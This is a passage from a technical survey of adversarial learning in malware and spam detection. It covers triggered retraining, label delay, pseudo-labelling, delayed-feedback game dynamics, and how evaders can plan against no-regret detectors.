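| Triggered by outlier test | 0.949 | Over 65% |
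| Triggered by clustering test | 0.948 | Over 58% |
| Triggered by two-sample test | 0.938 | Over 69% |

With the outlier test, triggered retraining kept about 87% of the accuracy gained by constant retraining, with about a third as many retrainings. But the experiments were generous. The classifiers separated malware families from each other, rather than malware from harmless apps. The researchers tuned each classifier on its test samples, and describe the results as an upper bound rather than the performance to expect in a realistic deployment. They also chose the trigger settings after seeing how well each one did.

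The researchers also tested each retrained model on the 20 samples immediately after its 30 training samples. Constant retraining therefore involved almost none of the delay that reduced the catch rate in the two-tactic calculation.

An earlier study, *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2023), did use harmless apps. It trained three published detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them on 28 quarters of data from 2013 to 2019, with ten harmless apps for every malicious one. One version of each detector was retrained every quarter, and another only when its performance (the average of the share of malware caught and the share of harmless apps passed) fell far enough below its earlier average. Shortfalls were added up from quarter to quarter, so several small drops could trigger retraining as well as one large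 one.

The scheduled version retrained 28 times. The triggered version retrained eight times for the detector DroidDet and seven times each for Drebin and MaMaDroid, and its performance was 2.3% lower on average. Retraining less often saved computation but not necessarily labelling, because the trigger measured performance, which requires true labels. The study assumed that these were available at each retraining. The tests in the 2026 study can detect a change without labels, but retraining still requires them.

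Molina-Coronado and colleagues also varied how much data they used for quarterly retraining. Retraining on only the latest 100 apps gave an average performance of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the latest 1,000 and 0.80 for the whole history. Frequent retraining is therefore not enough if each new model learns from too few samples.

Neither study can show how evaders would respond to a different retraining schedule, because the recorded malware was written to get past whatever defences were in use at the time, not the detector under test. The studies therefore measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated as malware drifts, but not whether faster retraining makes evaders switch sooner. The calculation above has the same limit, since it assumes that evaders switch every 10 days regardless of the retraining schedule.

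Triggered retraining may also be easier to exploit than these results suggest. The two-sample test compares each batch only with the previous one, so evaders who change their malware slowly enough could change it greatly over time without triggering retraining. To measure how evaders react to retraining, a provider would have to vary its schedule on live traffic and record how soon they change tactics after each new model.

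## Label delay: how late verification changes the dynamics

Label delay is the time between a sample's arrival and the moment the detector can train on it, once someone has established whether it was malicious. The calculations in the previous section assumed a delay of three days, but it is often much longer. A short delay weakens a detector's regret guarantee only moderately, but a delay of just one round can stop an otherwise convergent method from converging.

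### Where the delay comes from

Malware researchers usually take their labels from antivirus products, often through VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with more than sixty of them. Vendors revise their verdicts as they learn more about a file. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which the products took about 19 days to detect most threats, and labels sometimes needed 20 to 30 days to settle. Other research it cites gives waits ranging from ten days to more than two years. *AVMiner* (2022) describes a study that followed the labels of 14,000 samples for a year and found that vendors influence one another, so agreement between products is weaker evidence than it would be if each vendor judged independently.

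Expert review takes skilled staff, who are scarce. *TESSERACT* (2018) cites an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand, while *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) reports that the antivirus company McAfee was receiving over 300,000 a day. Even a small daily shortfall grows into a long queue. If 100 suspicious files arrive each day and analysts label 80, the backlog after a year is 7,300 files, and a new file waits about three months.

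Sandboxes, which run a file in isolation and record what it does, are faster than analysts but also have queues. *Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes, 2024) points out that even large antivirus companies can't run all the files they receive.

In card fraud, the label often comes from a chargeback, the reversal of a payment after the cardholder disputes it. The cardholder first has to notice the payment, so the label can take weeks or months to arrive. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report the delays for a different system in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. That system accepts or refuses transactions at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels typically take 10 days, and checking and deploying a retrained model takes another 28. Even with instant labels, the newest model's training data would be four weeks old on its first day of use.

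### Labels that never arrive

Some samples never get a label because analysts check only the items the detector flags. Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting", since a taster learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Mail filters often have the opposite problem, because recipients complain about spam that gets through but rarely look at blocked messages.

One-sided feedback, where analysts label only the items the detector blocks, can make a poor model look like the right one. In the two-tactic game, suppose evaders use A 30% of the time and B the rest. A detector that concentrates on A blocks 90% of A and 30% of B. Out of every 100 malicious items, it blocks 27 that use A and 21 that use B, so A makes up 56% of the labelled malicious samples.

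Concentrating on A is the better choice whenever A's share exceeds 30%, so these samples seem to confirm the current model. An operator relying on the labels would switch to B only if A's true share fell below 12.5%. Labels collected while the detector concentrates on B have the opposite bias, so the operator would switch to A only if A's true share passed 56%. Between 12.5% and 56%, the labels make whichever model is already in use look better, however long the operator waits for them.

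Analysts can correct the bias by also examining a random 2% of the items that pass and counting each one 50 times, so that the labelled samples match the true mix of tactics on average. Most of these checks will turn up legitimate items, but checking only the items the classifier is least certain about would miss malicious items that it confidently passes.

### What delay adds to regret

Suppose the labels are *d* rounds late, so that the detector chooses its model for round *t* using labels only up to round *t* − *d* − 1. With *d* = 0, this is the usual setting. One remedy is to divide the history among several learners, an approach that Ao, Cen and Chi (2022), in *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games*, trace to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) and to Joulani and colleagues (2013). With Hedge, it works as follows:

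1. The detector runs *d* + 1 separate copies of Hedge, which take turns choosing the model.
2. By the time a copy's next turn comes, the labels from its last turn have arrived. Each copy therefore faces an ordinary problem without delay, lasting *T*/(*d* + 1) rounds.
3. Each copy has a regret of at most √(*T* ln *N*/(2(*d* + 1))). Adding up the *d* + 1 copies gives a total of at most √(*d* + 1) × √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

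With 100 models and 10,000 rounds, a delay of nine rounds raises the bound from about 152 to about 480, or from 0.015 to 0.048 per round. For a bank with daily rounds and a combined delay of 38 days, the bound would rise by a factor of √39, or about 6.2.

No method can avoid growth with √(*d* + 1), because evaders can exploit late labels just as they can exploit a detector that is updated on a fixed schedule, once every *d* + 1 rounds. By this measure, getting labels six days late does as much harm as updating weekly.

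Running separate copies wastes data, because with a nine-round delay each copy learns from only a tenth of it. A single copy of Hedge that uses whatever labels it has is also safe if its step size η is small enough. The *d* missing losses can change its expected loss by at most η*d*/4 per round. With the best step size, the factor becomes √(2*d* + 1) and the bound in the example becomes about 661.

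### Why one round of delay can prevent convergence

For any fixed delay, the regret per round still goes to zero. Convergence is more fragile because, in games like the running example, it depends on a small pull toward the equilibrium, and delay creates a push of similar size away from it.

In a game where the catch rate is 0.48 + *xy*, with *x* and *y* the detector's and evader's distances from equilibrium, small simultaneous steps of size *s* move play around the equilibrium by about *s* radians per round. If both sides learn about each other *m* rounds late, each responds to a position about *ms* radians behind the current one. Their steps then point slightly outwards, which increases the distance from equilibrium by a fraction of about *ms*² per round, on top of the *s*²/2 that simultaneous steps add even without delay.

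Optimism works against this by extrapolating. A player who gives the extrapolation a weight of *n* responds to the newest available payoff plus *n* times its latest change, which pulls play inwards by about *ns*². Ordinary optimism has *n* = 1. The distance therefore grows by a fraction of about

(*m* − *n* + 1/2)*s*²

in each round. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, prove this for matching pennies. Their main text gives the growth rate as *m* − *n* + 1/2, leaving out the step size, but the appendix multiplies it by (2η)², where their 2η corresponds to *s*. Halving the step size therefore makes the spiral four times slower without changing its direction.

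Without delay, ordinary optimism has a rate of −*s*²/2 and converges. One round of delay raises the rate to +*s*²/2, the same as for plain steps without delay. The table gives the factor by which the distance changes over 100 rounds in the running example, with *s* = 0.1 and both sides equally delayed.

| Delay *m* | Plain steps | Ordinary optimism, *n* = 1 | Extra weight, *n* = *m* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
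| 0 | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0.63 |

Fujimoto and colleagues also show that any delay removes optimism's advantage in regret. The two players' combined regret would otherwise stay below a constant however long they play, but with delay it grows at least as fast as √*T*, which is no better than plain learning. They prove this only for strategies that can take any value, but their simulations with proper probabilities had the same outcome.

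They assume that both players are delayed, which doesn't fit detection well. Spammers can find out within minutes whether a test message passed, while the provider waits for labels. We can adapt the example so that the evaders respond to each new model at once and only the detector's information is one round late. Plain steps then multiply the squared distance by 1 + *s*² per round, exactly as when neither side is delayed and both move simultaneously, so the steady cycle seen with turn-taking becomes an outward spiral. An optimistic detector, which would converge without the delay, drifts outwards very slowly. If the detector raises its weight to *n* = 2, play converges again, about as fast as it did with *n* = 1 and no delay.

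### Predicting further ahead

As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues propose setting *n* = *m* + 1, so that the prediction covers the delay and one more round. They prove that the deployed strategies then converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, including games with many players who interact in pairs, and that combined regret is constant again.

In simulations of matching pennies with a delay of ten rounds, regret oscillated and stayed large for weights of 9 or less, but settled at a small value for weights of 11 or more. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a delay of four rounds, play moved away from equilibrium with weights of 3 and 4 and converged to it with weights of 5 and 6.

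For a delay of *m* rounds, the regret guarantee requires steps shorter by a factor of (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2, and the regret bound grows by the same factor, which is 55 at a delay of nine rounds. Without shorter steps, extra weight may not be enough to keep regret small. With a delay of 30 rounds and a weight of 35, regret was still large at the step size used.

Extrapolation also amplifies noise, which the model leaves out because its players observe exact payoffs. With a weight of 10, the newest batch of labels, including its sampling errors, counts 11 times as much as an older batch.

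*Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) derives the method's convergence rate when strategies can take any value. The distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends strongly on the delay. The paper compares the weight *m* + 1 with a larger weight of 3*m*/2 + 1, which predicts further ahead than the delay requires.

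| Weight on prediction | Rounds needed, as proved | Rounds needed, in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *m* + 1 | Grow as *m*⁵ | Grow as *m*³ |
| 3*m*/2 + 1 | Grow as *m*² log *m* | Grow as *m* |

In the simulations, doubling a long delay made convergence take about eight times as long with the smaller weight but only about twice as long with the larger one. The larger weight helps partly because it allows larger steps. With a delay of ten rounds in matching pennies, the best step size was 0.022 for the larger weight and 0.011 for the smaller one.

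Running *m* + 1 copies of ordinary optimism in turn, as in the regret argument, also makes the number of rounds grow in proportion to *m*, but the copies need more memory, and the evaders would have to divide their learning in the same way. The convergence proofs for extra prediction also assume that both sides use it.

Penalties can also stabilize play. Ao and colleagues study optimistic Hedge with a penalty that discourages each player from concentrating on a few options. When delays are random, play still converges exponentially but needs smaller steps, and the number of rounds needed to come within ε of equilibrium grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the delay is constant and known, using one step size for the prediction and another for the update restores the 1/ε rate. If delays are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, Ao and colleagues prove convergence only for the players' averaged strategies.

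In the running example, shorter steps help once there is a penalty. Suppose the evaders respond at once, the detector's labels are one round late, and the detector has a penalty of strength μ but no optimism. The squared distance is multiplied by 1 − *s*μ + *s*² per round on average, so play converges if the step size *s* is below μ. The penalty's inward pull is proportional to *s* and the delay's outward push is proportional to *s*², so the pull outweighs the push when steps are short. Without a penalty, shorter steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it.

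### Delay in the one-number filter

Gradual evaders give the detector more room for delay. In the earlier filter with one adjustable penalty θ, spammers respond so that retraining moves the penalty from θ to *a* − *b*θ. If the labels are *d* rounds late, the rule becomes

θₜ₊₁ = *a* − *b*θₜ₋d.

The error is multiplied by −*b* once every *d* + 1 rounds. Retraining still converges whenever *b* is below 1, but it takes *d* + 1 times as long. With *b* = 0.8 and a one-round delay, the error takes about 42 rounds to fall below 1% of its initial size, compared with 21 without delay.

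Delay can turn convergence into growing swings if the provider moves only part of the way towards the retrained value. Let *s* be the fraction of the distance it moves. Without delay, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *s*(1 + *b*). The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires *s* to be below 2/(1 + *b*).

With a one-round delay, the error *e* follows

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *s*)*e*ₜ − *sbe*ₜ₋₁.

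Solutions of the form λᵗ must satisfy λ² − (1 − *s*)λ + *sb* = 0. The product of the two roots is *sb*, so if *sb* exceeds 1, at least one root is larger than 1 in size and the swings grow. If *sb* is below 1, both roots are smaller than 1 in size for any step up to a full refit, and the swings die out. When *b* is above 1, the step *s* therefore has to stay below 1/*b* for the swings to die out. When *b* is below 1, they die out for any step up to a full refit.

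For *b* = 3, one round of delay lowers the largest safe step from 0.5 to 0.33. The table uses a step of 0.4, which lies between these limits. The stable point is 1, and the penalty starts at 0.5.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty, no delay** | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| **Penalty, one-round delay** | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.78 | 1.11 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 2.18 |

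Delay also makes the swings longer. The penalty overshoots for several rounds before the mistake shows up in the labels, whereas without delay it alternates between high and low. At a delay of nine rounds, the largest safe step falls to about 0.07.

The provider could instead keep each model in place until labels arrive for the samples that reflect it. With a one-round delay, this means updating every second round. The original limit of 0.5 then applies again, and a step of 0.25 reaches the stable point in a single update. But the detector then reacts more slowly to changes unrelated to its model, such as a new scam.

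Delay has a similar effect in evolutionary game theory. In its standard models, strategies that earn more than average spread through a population, and some mixed equilibria are stable when payoffs take effect immediately. If payoffs are delayed, the mix can overshoot and oscillate. In a simple version, the deviation near equilibrium changes at a rate of −*k* times its value τ time units earlier. The oscillations die out if *k*τ is below π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is above. These equilibria tolerate some delay because the dynamics pull the population back towards them. The two-tactic game has no such pull without optimism or a penalty, so even a short delay makes play spiral outwards.

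### Testing detectors with late labels

Most published tests give the detector each label as soon as the sample arrives, which can make the detector look much better than it would be in use. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* found that, on files submitted to VirusTotal, training on labels that did not yet exist when the test files appeared raised the measured detection rate from 72% to 91%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

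In an early simulation, Ceschin and colleagues tested detectors that retrain when the data change. They ran a continuously learning classifier on a large collection of Android apps, with and without a drift detector called ADWIN. With immediate labels, ADWIN improved detection considerably. With labels one day late, the classifier did better overall without ADWIN, and its precision with ADWIN (the share of flagged apps that were malicious) fell to half its original level. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that by the time ADWIN reacts, the data used for retraining are already out of date.

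This is a large effect for a one-day delay. In the previous section's calculation, a one-day delay lowered the catch rate by only 0.05 when evaders switched tactics every ten days. Some threats change much faster. Ceschin and colleagues cite a finding that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. The simulation tested only one classifier and one drift detector, so it doesn't show that drift detection is generally useless when labels are late.

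Simonetto and colleagues find a similar bias at the bank, using about 1.1 million transactions over 5.6 years. Ignoring the labelling and deployment delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well the drift detectors could limit performance loss.

Botacin and Gomes measure the harm to users as exposure, which counts each malicious file once for every period in which it goes undetected. They fed a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) 250 batches of 500 Android apps and kept false alarms below 1%. Delayed labels increased exposure by about 50% on average and by up to 75%. They then added a second classifier that supplied provisional labels until the sandbox produced the true ones. They report in their list of findings that this reduced exposure by about 30%, but in the abstract that it reduced the loss to 30% of its original value, which would be a much larger benefit.

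### Training on provisional labels

A detector can also produce provisional labels itself through pseudo-labelling, in which it treats its confident predictions as true labels and retrains on them. This can reinforce its mistakes. If the detector confidently classifies a new kind of malware as benign, it adds those samples to its benign training data and becomes even more confident that they are harmless.

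*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) presents a method to limit this. The method uses a different confidence threshold for each of the two classes and adjusts the thresholds as the data change. It also trains on blends of pairs of samples, which makes the classifier's confidence scores more realistic. The detector receives no true labels after the initial training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of malware caught, for the base classifier that worked best with ADAPT on each dataset.

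| Test data | No retraining | ADAPT | Retraining on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| Windows files, 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows files, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

On the Android data, where malware changed most, pseudo-labels produced between half and two-thirds of the improvement that true labels did. ADAPT could exceed the results in the last column because the version tested there left out ADAPT's other training techniques.

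Earlier methods were less reliable than ADAPT, and one of them flagged 92% of the harmless files in the 2018 Windows data. On the longer Android test, ADAPT also mislabeled more benign apps as malware over time, especially after four years. Its thresholds were set to avoid labeling malware as benign, even if more benign apps were labeled as malware. Before the monthly adjustments, a benign pseudo-label on that dataset required at least 96% confidence, while a malware pseudo-label required only 63% to 70%. For one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%.

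If evaders knew that a detector trained on its own predictions, they could send samples designed to corrupt its training. These tests used recorded malware, which could not adapt in this way. Alam and colleagues leave the defence against such poisoning to future work.

A few true labels may help more than many provisional ones. In a further experiment on the 2020–2021 Android data, experts labelled the 50 apps the classifier was least certain about each month. The F1 score was 81.3 without pseudo-labels and 81.7 with them. Retraining on true labels in the main experiment scored only 68.3, so the two experiments are probably not directly comparable.

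The order in which a detector uses expert labels and pseudo-labels may also matter. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) retrains the detector on expert labels first, so that it is already partly updated when it guesses the pseudo-labels and early errors are less likely to spread.

Labels can also be collected too early, before the antivirus labels have settled. *SEED* (2026) stores old samples and replays them in later retraining so that the detector doesn't forget them. A wrong label in this store does repeated damage because the detector keeps training on it. The method therefore waits for labels to settle before adding samples, and the paper tests delays of 1, 3 and 11 months. Evaders may have dropped a tactic by then, so a store that updates this slowly is mainly useful against tactics that come back.

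## Which side the dynamics favour

One side can appear to be winning an arms race because the payoffs favour it, because it benefits from moving last, or because the path of play gives it more than the value of the game.

The value of the game depends only on the payoffs, not on how the two sides learn. In the two-tactic game it is 0.48, so 52% of malicious items get through at equilibrium. Spammers who need 55% to get through would eventually give up, while those who need 50% would carry on. Better models change the value by changing the payoffs. If a detector concentrating on tactic B caught 80% of it instead of 60%, the value would rise to 0.55.

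Moving last helps when the other side plays a pure strategy and its choice is visible. The detector catches 60% if it moves last and 30% if the evaders do, but randomising removes the difference. Bagunu's suggestion that whichever side trained last has a temporary edge refers to this kind of advantage.

Cycling matters for the path of play, but by itself it favours neither side. The table shows the average catch rate for different cycle timings in the two-tactic game.

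| Timing | Average catch rate | Compared with the value |
|---|---|---|
| Evaders respond at once to each new model | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| Both sides adjust continuously, in small amounts | 0.48 | 0 |
| Each of the four states lasts equally long | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Detector responds at once to each new tactic | 0.75 | +0.27 |

If the two sides alternate between A and B and the detector is up to date for a share *f* of the time, its average catch rate is 0.25 + 0.5*f*. It therefore gains from the cycle only when *f* is above 46%. An operator who sees a cycle has to measure the average catch rate to find out which side benefits.

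### What a planning evader can always secure

Most of the evaders discussed so far react to the current detector without looking ahead. An evader who knows the retraining rule can also choose what to send for its effect on the next detector. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyses a player who plans this way against an opponent whose external regret per round goes to zero.

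They prove that the planner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, the average payoff it would earn by committing to a mix of tactics first and letting the detector best-respond. The planner doesn't need to know which no-regret rule the detector uses. It slightly adjusts the mix it would choose as leader so that one model is strictly better for the detector than any other. Each round the detector uses a different model then adds a fixed amount to its regret, so a no-regret detector can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds.

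The proof assumes that no model is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of the others does at least as well against every tactic. It also assumes a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner earns less than its Stackelberg value, so the guarantee may not hold for evaders who face several providers at once.

### How much more it can gain in a zero-sum game

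In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value, and the planner's total payoff over *T* rounds can exceed *T* times that value by at most the detector's regret. For Hedge with two models and 10,000 rounds, this bound is the guarantee derived earlier, a catch rate of at least 47.4%.

The planner can collect part of this allowance because Hedge reacts one round late. After a round of A, the detector shifts towards A, and the evader can switch to B. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, prove that alternating like this can earn the evader an extra total proportional to η*T*, where η is Hedge's step size. The evader needs an equilibrium mix of tactics against which at least two of the detector's models do equally well overall but perform differently on some tactic in the mix.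 The two-tactic game meets this condition.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, extend the result to other regularised learning rules and add a second source of profit for the evader, inversely proportional to the step size η. The evader earns this profit while the detector is still using models that do badly against the evader's mix. A larger step size reduces this profit but increases the first kind. The evader's total profit is smallest, of order √*T*, when the detector uses a step size of order 1/√*T*.

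In the two-tactic game, this gain is tiny. Suppose the detector runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds with the usual step size of about 0.024, and the evader always uses the tactic with the lower catch rate against the current probabilities. The evader is caught about 7 fewer times in total, so the catch rate falls from 48% to about 47.9%. When the detector was instead retrained on its whole history, evaders who could predict its newest model cut the catch rate to about 27%. Knowing the retraining rule helps an evader far more against a deterministic detector than against one that randomises and changes its probabilities slowly.

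The planner also has little freedom in its average mix. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that the planner's gain above the value equals the detector's regret minus what the planner gives up when its average mix departs from an equilibrium mix. In the example, the regret is at most 59. If the planner used A in 40% of rounds, the better model would catch 54%, and the planner would give up 600 over 10,000 rounds. To gain anything, it must keep its average use of A between about 28.5% and 31%, so any gain must come from the order of its moves.

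According to the same paper, errors in the detector's feedback do not generally protect it. With mean-zero errors and a step size that shrinks as 1/√*t*, a planner can still gain an amount of order √*T*. To do so, the planner must know the update rule and the detector's average response to the errors, and that response must be exploitable. Noisy labels are therefore a poor substitute for deliberate randomisation.

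### Exploiting the detector's memory

When interests are not strictly opposed, a planner may gain a fixed amount in every round. The risk arises when the learner uses a mean-based rule, which almost never picks a model whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Hedge, EXP3 and common versions of follow the perturbed leader are mean-based. Deng and colleagues show the problem in a game where the planner has two options and the learner has three. The labels in this table are an interpretation of the game for detection, and each cell gives the evader's payoff and then the detector's.

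| | Specialist in the old tactic | Specialist in the new tactic | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old tactic** | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **New tactic** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The evader's Stackelberg value is 0. If the evader commits to the new tactic more than half the time, the detector uses the specialist in that tactic and the evader gets −2. If the evader makes any other commitment, it can't average more than 0.

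By changing tactics over time, it can average 1:

1. For the first half of the game, the evader uses the old tactic. The detector learns to use the specialist in that tactic, and the evader earns about 0.
2. The evader then switches permanently to the new tactic. The first specialist's small lead soon disappears.
3. The specialist in the new tactic would now be the best choice, but it has a deficit of *T*/2 from the first half. It needs the whole second half to make this up.
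4. The generalist therefore has the best record for almost all of the second half, and the evader earns 2 per round.

The detector's external regret is close to zero, because no single model would have done noticeably better over the whole game. But in each round when it used the generalist, the specialist in the new tactic would have earned 1 more. Swap regret is the total the detector could have gained by choosing one replacement for each model and using it in every round where it had used that model. Here it is about *T*/2.

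In this example, the detector earns about 0 either way, so the evader's gain doesn't hurt it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both sides benefit when the learner uses a rule that its opponent can manipulate. If evaders can plan around a simple rule, an operator should therefore check its own losses before giving the rule up.

### Learners that resist planning

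Deng and colleagues prove that if a detector's swap regret per round goes to zero, no planner can average more than its Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that also goes to zero. For a detector with only two models, A and B, low external regret is enough, because it implies low swap regret. The only replacements are to use A throughout, to use B throughout, or to exchange the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains. The detector in the running example would therefore be safe from this kind of manipulation even if the game were general-sum.

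Detectors with more models can convert an ordinary no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews this conversion, which Blum and Mansour introduced in the 2000s. For games given by a table of payoffs, low swap regret is also necessary for a rule to resist manipulation in general.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) extends this to games in which players have private information or make several moves in sequence. A table of every possible strategy in such games can be enormous. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that limits a planner's total gain above its Stackelberg value to order √(*dT*), where *d* is the dimension of the game.

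This protection stops the planner from gaining more than a leader would, but a leader may already do well, so the detector can still get a poor result. Like external regret, swap regret evaluates alternatives on the samples that actually arrived, so it ignores how a different detector would have changed those samples. In the earlier example of the loose and strict filters, a provider that always uses the loose filter has no swap regret, although the strict filter would have halved its weekly loss.

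### How hard it is to compute a plan

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis showed in 2024 that, in general-sum games, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best plan against a learner that best-responds to its whole history, unless P = NP. Their proof left open whether a planner could efficiently come within a small loss per round. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman ruled this out for Hedge in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025). They encoded a version of the travelling salesman problem in a game, so that a planner who could always get close to the best total would solve that problem, which is believed to be intractable.

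*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based rules. The problem stays hard even if the planner may randomise in every round. In zero-sum games, by contrast, planning is almost unnecessary. A best response to the learner's current probabilities earns at least the game's value in each round, so its total falls short of the best possible plan's total by at most the learner's regret.

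These hardness results give a detector little security. They concern the worst games in a family whose size grows with the number of rounds, so they rule out only a method that works for every game. An evader needs just one profitable plan against one detector. In Deng and colleagues' example, the plan is to switch once, halfway through, and Assos and colleagues cite an efficient method for games in which each side has two options.

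### Delaying the detector's reaction

A detector can also discourage planning by reacting late. Suppose an evader discounts the future by a factor γ per round, so that a payoff one round from now is worth γ times as much as the same payoff today. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* considers a detector whose current model depends only on what happened at least *D* rounds ago. Whatever the evader does today can't affect the detector for *D* rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most it can gain later is

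γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and *D* = 50, this is 0.0052/0.1, or about 0.05. The evader won't give up more than that today to mislead the detector, so it acts almost short-sightedly. In the two-tactic game, suppose the detector concentrates on A. An evader that used A anyway, to keep the detector there, would raise its catch rate from 30% to 90%, an immediate loss of 0.6 that no later benefit could make up for.

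The detector's learning method must still tolerate small deceptions, in which the evader's response is only approximately best. The catch rates of the two tactics differ by |*p* − 0.4|, so when *p* is between about 0.35 and 0.45, an evader may use the worse tactic to mislead the detector.

The delay needed depends heavily on the evader's patience. The table gives the shortest delay that keeps the later gain at or below 0.05.

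| Discount factor per round | Delay needed | If a round lasts one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 rounds | About seven weeks |
| 0.99 | 757 rounds | About two years |
| 0.999 | 9,899 rounds | About 27 years |

A discount factor γ of 0.9 per day means that the evader values a payoff a week away at less than half of the same payoff today. This may describe someone who expects to lose an account within days, but a criminal group that plans to operate for years is far more patient. As γ approaches 1, the required delay grows without limit, and the method gives no protection against evaders who don't discount. The swap-regret guarantee doesn't have this weakness because Deng and colleagues' planner counts every round equally.

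Reacting late can also increase regret. Running *D* copies of a learning rule in turn, as with late labels, can multiply its regret by *D*. Collecting feedback in batches often gives lower regret. In security games, where a defender spreads protection over *n* targets, the regret is of order *n*(log *T* + 1/(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors, so the evader's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For linear classifiers facing people who alter their features, patience multiplies the regret bound by (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4), or about 1.8 when γ is 0.9.

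These bounds compare the detector with a good fixed model, so they don't show what happens when evaders invent new tactics. If evaders in the two-tactic game switch every 100 days regardless of the detector, continuous retraining catches 73.5% with a three-day lag but only 50% with a 50-day lag. A deliberate delay therefore makes sense only if manipulation does more damage than slow adaptation. Some operators already have much of that delay because labels and deployments take time. At the bank where these take 38 days together, an evader with a daily discount factor of 0.9 could gain at most 0.18 later.

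### What tilts the outcome

Several features of a contest tend to favour one side, but each conclusion depends on assumptions that may fail in practice.

| Condition | Favours | Theorem or model | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that are costly to alter | Detector | In Balcan and colleagues' linear model, features that evaders can't shift far enough keep their meaning, which makes retraining stable | Evaders have a fixed budget for changing each feature |
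| Randomised or hidden models | Detector | By the minimax theorem, the best mix guarantees the value (0.48 in the example, compared with 0.3 for a fixed model) | Evaders can't identify the model drawn before they act |
| Memory of old tactics | Detector | Robinson's theorem and Hedge's regret bound both lead to the value of the game | The game is zero-sum with fixed payoffs, and the detector deploys a mixture |
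| Free testing against the deployed model | Evader | In the two-tactic game, probing each drawn model cuts the equilibrium detector's catch rate to 0.24 | The model stays in use long after evaders identify it |
| Cheap switching | Evader | Alternating best responses hold the detector to 0.25 | Evaders switch at once, and the detector trains only on the newest samples |
| Predictable updates | Evader | Hartline gives a proof that every deterministic rule can have a regret of at least 1/2 per round | Evaders know the rule and can make the chosen model fail completely while every other model succeeds |

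Raising the cost of evasion may not raise the catch rate. As noted earlier, a small penalty for using tactic B changes the detector's equilibrium mix but not the evaders', so the catch rate stays at 0.48. The penalty does reduce the evaders' profit, which may drive some of them out. Once the penalty hurts evaders more than a 0.6 increase in the catch rate would, B is never worth using, and the detector can concentrate on A and raise the catch rate to 0.9.

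The loss from switching also has a threshold. Suppose the detector catches up *R* days after each switch. Alternating evaders face an average catch rate of 25%, compared with 60% if they stay on B, so switching is worthwhile only if each switch loses them less than 0.35*R* days' worth of mail. That threshold is about two and a half days' worth if the detector takes a week to catch up, and about a third of a day's worth if it takes a day. Faster retraining can therefore stop evaders from switching even when each switch loses them fairly little mail.

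Hiding the model is less reliable than randomising it, because secrecy can increase a deterministic detector's mistakes, as Shao and colleagues found.

Memory can also hurt the detector. It helped the population-trained detector in the propaganda experiment, where the evaders adapted by trial and error. But in Deng and colleagues' game, the evader gains because the detector still counts a model's old failures against it. A detector can keep its old samples and prevent this by checking, for each model it has used, whether another would have done better in the rounds when it used that model.
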